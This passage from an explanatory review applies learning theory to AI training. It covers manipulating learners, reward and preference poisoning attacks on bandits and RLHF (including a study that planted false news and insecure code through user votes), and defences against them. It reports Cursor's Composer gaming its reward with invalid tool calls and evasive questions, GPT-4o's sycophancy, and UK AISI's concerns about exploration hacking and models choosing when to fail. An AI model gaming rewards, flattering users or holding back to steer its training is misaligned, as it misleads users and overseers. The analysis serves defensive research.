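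A capable language model might detect that the rebate had stopped, but it would need the invoices in chronological order. If its memory holds only totals, it can't distinguish 50 good weeks followed by 50 bad ones from 100 weeks that alternate between good and bad. None of the experiments described above tests a plan like this one on a negotiating agent.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to agree on the rebate before ordering. An agent can then decline a final price of $130 immediately, without having to learn from experience.

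Giving the agent fewer options also blocks this plan. If it could order only one pallet or none, Deng and colleagues' result for learners with two actions would apply, and no schedule could beat the best constant rebate by a growing amount. But the best constant rebate would then be $30, which would leave the buyer with nothing.

A third approach is to let a no-swap-regret algorithm choose the order size while the language model handles the conversation. The theory supports this, but the guarantee takes many deals to become useful. The rebate plan gained the supplier $10 a week over the benchmark. With the Blum–Mansour bound, the buyer needs about 7,600 deals, or nearly 150 years of weekly orders, before the guarantee alone rules out a gain that large. In practice the learner may do much better than this, as it did in the example. If the buyer's needs vary from week to week and the supplier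 can't see them, the algorithm must also cover whole purchasing plans.

Developers might instead train the model itself to have low swap regret. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, define a training penalty for this. Self-attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different places in its input, usually through several "heads" working in parallel. In a one-layer model, they find settings at which each head acts as one copy in the Blum–Mansour construction. These settings are a stationary point, so training would not move the model away once it was exactly there. Park and Ozdaglar do not prove that training would reach that point, and their result does not directly apply to a full language model that negotiates in words.

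Low swap regret, which an audit can check for, could also protect other people in the market. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two sellers with no external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a standard pricing model, but that sellers with no swap regret always meet its condition for ruling out collusion.

Other precautions are plausible but untested against a strategic counterpart. An agent could keep a full, dated log of its deals, since GPT-4 did better with complete histories than with totals. It could also review each deal afterwards, as agents in *TradeWar* do when they label a failure as a "superficial agreement trap" and record a lesson. Reminding the agent of its own beliefs looks less promising. When Sobotka and colleagues added a model's decoded beliefs to its prompt, its choices changed substantially, but its payoffs did not reliably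 improve.

Giving old deals less weight would have stopped the rebate plan within weeks. But an optimizer can also plan efficiently against a learner that remembers only a few rounds, so it may just switch to a different plan if the learner's memory is short.

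## Overseers and adversaries who shape a model during online training

A deployed model that its developer keeps retraining on user feedback is also a learner in a repeated interaction. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it.

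The terms of the earlier sections translate like this:

| In a repeated game | In online training |
|---|---|
| Round | one update of the model |
| Learner | the model, together with the rule that updates it |
| Actions | the model's possible behaviours |
| Payoffs | rewards computed from ratings and other feedback |
| Optimizer | anyone who supplies feedback or data with a plan in mind |

The biggest difference from a game is that the people who supply feedback set the model's rewards directly. In a game, the optimizer influences the learner's payoffs only through its own moves, which also affect its own payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis distinguish their optimizer, which acts through a game's payoffs, from attackers who control the feedback. Someone who could set every reward without reducing their own payoff could make any behaviour the model's best response. Their Stackelberg value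 would then be the highest payoff they could get, so no algorithm would count as manipulable. For training, it is more useful to ask how much feedback someone has to supply or alter to get the behaviour they want.

Most of the theorems below also assume that the learner has low regret, and nobody has proved this for a large neural network in online training. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only for convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one. The retrained learner in the opponent-shaping experiments sometimes had very high regret. The theorems therefore suggest what could happen in training but don't predict what will. They also mostly consider a single optimizer, whereas a popular model gets feedback from many people at once.

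### Steering learners with small payments

An overseer can be a benign optimizer. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) models an overseer who watches several no-regret learners play a game and can add payments to what they earn, but can't take anything away. The overseer wants them to play a chosen equilibrium in nearly every round while the average payment shrinks to zero.

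The Stag Hunt from the previous section shows how this can work. With its payoffs divided by four, each learner earns the following:

| | Other learner hunts stag | Other learner hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunts hares | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If both learners start out slightly inclined to hunt hares, they settle on hares and earn 0.25 each. If the overseer offers a payment of 1 to any learner that hunts stag while the other hunts hares, hunting stag earns 1 whatever the other learner does, and hunting hares earns at least 0.25 less. Over a million rounds, a multiplicative-weights learner has a regret of at most 1,665, so it can hunt hares in at most about 6,700 rounds. The overseer pays a learner only when the other one hunts hares, so it pays nothing once both hunt stag, and each learner receives at most about 6,700 in total, or less than 0.01 per round.

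In other games the target action may only tie with an alternative, and the learner would have no reason to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target action. A larger bonus makes the learners comply sooner, but the overseer has to pay it in nearly every round. If a learner's regret is $R$, the total cost is roughly

$$\alpha T+\frac{R}{\alpha},$$

where the second term covers the rounds in which some learner still plays something else. The cost is lowest at $\alpha=\sqrt{R/T}$, where it is $2\sqrt{RT}$. With regret of order $\sqrt T$, the total grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. For two multiplicative-weights learners with two actions each, Zhang and colleagues' exact formula gives these limits:

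| Rounds | Average payment to each learner | Rounds off target |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 0.73 | at most 37% |
| 1,000,000 | at most 0.23 | at most 12% |
| 100,000,000 | at most 0.07 | at most 4% |

(These limits hold for every such game, so they are much looser than the direct calculation for the Stag Hunt.)

A fixed total budget isn't enough to steer every no-regret learner. Suppose the overseer can spend at most 100, however long the game lasts. Zhang and colleagues construct a pair of learners that, after an opening period of 10,000 rounds, play a bad equilibrium whenever the overseer's payments leave it an equilibrium. When the payments are large enough that it no longer is one, the learners instead play actions that collect more than 1/2 from the overseer. The overseer can afford this fewer than 200 times, and those rounds add too little regret to break the learners' no-regret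 guarantee. The learners therefore play the bad equilibrium in all but about 10,200 rounds.

In a game with several moves, an overseer can steer most easily when it sees each learner's whole plan, including what the learner would have done in situations that never came up. If the overseer sees only the moves made, no fixed limit on the size of a single payment works in every game. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a version of the Stag Hunt with $n$ players, the overseer needs to encourage cooperation without also paying players who already cooperate. The situations where it can do this are so rare that each payment would have to exceed $n/2$. The overseer can still succeed if its largest payment grows slowly with $T$, but the average payment then shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$. The overseer also cannot steer players to some equilibria in which they randomize unless it can recommend an action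 to each player.

All this assumes that the overseer knows the learners' preferences. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an overseer can learn them through payments. Suppose that action A is worth 0.3 more to a learner than action B. The overseer runs its own no-regret algorithm, which chooses payments that keep the learner's total reward as low as possible. Over time, the average payment for B settles at about 0.3 more than the payment for A, which cancels the learner's preference and reveals its size. Simply raising the payment for B until the learner switches would reveal little, because the timing of the switch depends on the learner's whole history.

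With several learners, the overseer uses signals to study them one at a time. This takes a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, whereas Brown and colleagues' optimizer, which couldn't pay, sometimes needed exponentially many. The overseer can then steer the learners almost as well as one who knew their payoffs from the start.

### What this would justify about rewarding a model

If several models train together and get stuck in a bad equilibrium, these results give some reason to think that modest bonuses could move them to a better one without a large permanent subsidy. The overseer would need to know how fast the models' regret grows, but not which algorithms they use.

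The case for steering a single model with only small total changes to its rewards is much weaker, because for a single learner an equilibrium is just an action that already earns it the most. Suppose a shortcut earns the model 0.2 more than doing a task properly. An overseer who can only add rewards must add more than 0.2 for doing the task properly in nearly every round, for as long as training lasts. An overseer who can also subtract rewards could subtract 0.3 for each shortcut. Doing the task properly would then earn 0.1 more, and the overseer would have to apply the penalty only in the few rounds when the model still took the shortcut.

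A developer can subtract reward with almost no effort, but has to notice the shortcut first. The theory assumes that the overseer can see which action the learner took, while real rewards depend on rough measurements. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these never brought a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. It noticed the second when monitoring showed a change in how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward again. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such shortcuts harder to exploit, because they complain when their work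 doesn't get done.

Even with a perfect reward, low regret doesn't determine how a neural network will behave on unfamiliar prompts, or what it would do if the rewards stopped. It only limits how often a learner picks a worse action from a fixed list, in rounds that count toward its reward.

### Poisoned rewards

An adversary can use penalties in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) began the study of *reward poisoning* in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. In the paper's setting, each action's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average. The attacker sees each action the learner takes and the resulting reward, and can change the reward before it reaches the learner. It wants the learner to choose a target action almost every time, while keeping the total change to the rewards small.

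Suppose the target action gives an average reward of 0.4 and the only alternative gives 0.6. The attacker could raise the target's reward by slightly more than 0.2 whenever the learner chose it, but over a million rounds these changes would total about 200,000. Lowering the alternative's reward by 0.3 whenever the learner chose it would require much less total change. The alternative would then seem 0.1 worse than the target, so a learner with a regret of at most 3,000 would choose it at most 30,000 times, and the changes would total at most 9,000.

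Many bandit algorithms have regret that grows only like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, and the total change an attacker must make to their rewards grows just as slowly, so squaring the number of rounds only doubles it. Jun and colleagues show how to keep the total change this small without knowing the average rewards in advance, for two widely used algorithms including UCB, which favours actions it has tried less often. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the change needed against UCB to order $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved that no attack can do much better.

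Learners designed for adversaries, such as EXP3, are no safer. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker can make any no-regret bandit learner choose a target action in all but $o(T)$ rounds, while changing the rewards by only $o(T)$ in total. The attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows. The learner cannot distinguish an attack from an environment in which the altered rewards are real, so its no-regret guarantee applies to the altered rewards and helps the attacker.

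In their general case, if regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order $T^{3/4}$, the same order as the overseer's payments. Like the overseer, the attacker has to trade off a large advantage for the target action against a small change to the reward in each round. An algorithm whose regret grows more slowly can be attacked with a smaller total change, because it follows the feedback more closely whether or not the feedback is true.

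Defences aim to keep regret low on the true rewards. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) mentions algorithms whose regret rises with the amount of corruption, and others that use robust statistics. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes one such statistic in its comparisons, a trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest rewards recorded for each action and averages the rest.

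Trimming helps if only a few of an action's rewards are false. In the attack above, the attacker alters every reward for the alternative. Those rewards are at most 3% of the record, but they are all the evidence the learner has about that action.

Even perfect robustness wouldn't stop every attack. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that attract equally many clicks. A recommender that always shows the first has no regret, so a guarantee of low regret can't protect the seller of the second. But an attacker with a limited budget doesn't always succeed. For a class of reinforcement-learning problems, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) distinguishes environments that an attacker can exploit from ones that are intrinsically robust.

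### Votes from ordinary users

Language models usually learn from people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These judgements are often votes or choices between two answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such feedback affects a model less directly than a numerical reward does, and that its effect is harder to predict.

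Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much a single user with no special access could change a model this way. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but couldn't write the answers. The researchers mixed its votes with ordinary feedback, trained a model on the mixture, and then asked the model about the same subjects in a normal way. Most of the results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. With 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker, the model behaved as follows:

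| What the attacker promoted | Model picks it from two options | Model produces it in a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts | no, it returns to its original answer |
| False financial news | 81% | no, it returns to its original answer |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the made-up animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The attack barely changed the model's scores on a general knowledge test.

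The results for free answers are more relevant to real use, and they are mixed. The attack succeeded with insecure code, which the model already knew how to write, but mostly failed to plant new facts. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false claims appeared in only 16% of free answers. The figures in the table come from KTO, which learns from individual up and down votes. The effects were much smaller with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The model then picked the made-up animal about 11% of the time and mentioned it in 5% of free answers, though Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable.

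Ordinary feedback didn't dilute the attack much. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary votes are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. This resembles the problem with trimmed means. An attacker who supplies 1% of all feedback may supply nearly all the feedback on an obscure subject. A developer who wants to detect this should check what share of the votes comes from one account or group, both on each subject and overall.

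The experiments used small open models and a few subjects, and commercial developers may have safeguards that would stop such an attack. Unlike the optimizer in the three-action game, the attacker kept the same strategy throughout, rewarding the behavior it wanted.

### Sycophancy without a strategist

Feedback can steer a model badly even when nobody intends it to. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

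Users can sincerely prefer an agreeable answer in the moment without wanting a sycophantic assistant. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The votes may not have been the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

By this theory's standard, the model may have learned well. If agreeable answers did get more votes, a learner with no regret on those votes would have given more agreeable answers. OpenAI's tests relied partly on the same kind of evidence. It tried the new version on a small number of users, whose votes, preferences and usage seemed positive. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no test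 specifically for sycophancy before release, and has since said it would add one and treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

Some raters have an agenda and may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose three raters want a model's formality to be 2, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the developer averages their answers, the result is 4.3, but the third rater can move it to 5.7 by answering 10. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 5 either way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows a small gain. Strategyproofness wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o episode if the votes were sincere.

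### Could separate records protect training?

A no-swap-regret learner resists manipulation in games because it evaluates each action by what happened when it played that action. A developer might similarly be able to protect a model by judging feedback separately for each rewarded behaviour. None of the work described here tests this in online training, so what follows is conjecture.

Keeping a separate record for each behaviour wouldn't stop reward poisoning. A learner with low swap regret also has low external regret, so Ma and Zhou's attack on no-regret learners works on it too. If someone falsifies the feedback on every alternative, each record will contain the same false information.

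They might help against an adversary that changes course. Imagine a coding model that can run all its tests, ask a person for a review, or submit its work unchecked. Suppose feedback arrives in this pattern, which copies the learner's payoffs in the three-action game:

| | Run all tests | Ask for a review | Submit unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 500 updates | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the next 500 updates | −1 | 1 | 0 |

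As in that game, a learner that adds up all past feedback would submit its work unchecked from about update 550 until the end, while the simplified no-swap-regret learner would start asking for reviews within a few updates of that point. A filter that looked for votes in favour of unchecked work would find none, because nobody ever rewarded it. An adversary who could reward unchecked work directly wouldn't need this indirect method, so the no-swap-regret learner's protection would matter mainly when other safeguards already block direct rewards.

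Applying the idea to a real model would be difficult. The learner in this example gets feedback on all three behaviours at every update, but users rate only the answers they see, so the developer would have to estimate their ratings of the alternatives. A language model also has no fixed list of behaviours, and the number of rounds needed for low swap regret rises quickly with the number of behaviours. Finally, all behaviours share the same weights, so feedback on one can change another. Park and Ozdaglar's one-layer model, whose attention heads can act as separate copies, is still far from solving these problems.

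A developer could more easily use separate records as a check. Once a behaviour became common, the developer could collect ratings from only the occasions when the model showed it, have people rate alternative answers to the same prompts, and see whether any of these would now be rated higher. This would catch a model that was avoiding a good behaviour because of old feedback. It might not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy if the same users had judged the alternatives, because they might still have preferred flattery.

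### What the UK AI Security Institute asks of theory

UK AISI has published lists of open problems for outside researchers, and several concern these gaps. One is whether training converges. The institute's early work focuses on debate, in which AI systems train on a game meant to make honesty the winning strategy. *Learning Theory* points out that a proof about the game's equilibrium is useful only if training gets close enough to it, and asks whether learning theory can detect when it hasn't. It also asks whether some class of learning algorithms provably approaches an equilibrium when opponents are reshuffled every round, and how much the players could lose in the worst case.

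Low regret also allows occasional failures. Online training can keep a model up to date with the situations it meets in use, but it limits only the average error. If a model is honest in 99.9% of a million answers, 1,000 answers are still dishonest. Standard theory treats such failures as random. UK AISI warns that an advanced model might be able to choose when to fail, and suggests averaging over many outputs so that no important decision depends on a single answer.

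In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI asks for incentives that lead strategic AI agents to good equilibria. Training differs from most economic models because the developer can change what the agent wants in response to what it does, and an agent that knows this may act to avoid the change. The institute suggests treating possible training environments as the contracts a principal can offer. In economic theory, linear (fixed-share) contracts are optimal for a principal who doesn't know everything the agent could do, but the institute notes that this result holds only if no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the principal. Nobody can safely assume this about an advanced AI system, so the institute asks what arrangement would be best without that assumption.

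A strategic model could also steer an overseer who learns, by anticipating how the overseer will revise the rewards in response to its behaviour. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks for training procedures that withstand strategic manipulation by the model. It describes one form, *exploration hacking*, in which a model holds back its best answers so that training can't reinforce them. The institute proposes training models to do this so that researchers can test ways of detecting and preventing it. For a game between two models, it suggests freezing one player and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen player's reward doesn't fall much, that player probably wasn't holding back.

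*Learning Theory* raises two further questions that apply directly to models that keep training after deployment. The first is how quickly repeated fine-tuning erodes a model's safety constraints, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate. The second is whether, when a model helps choose its own training data, a test running alongside training can detect that the model is reinforcing a reward hack faster than its human overseers can respond.
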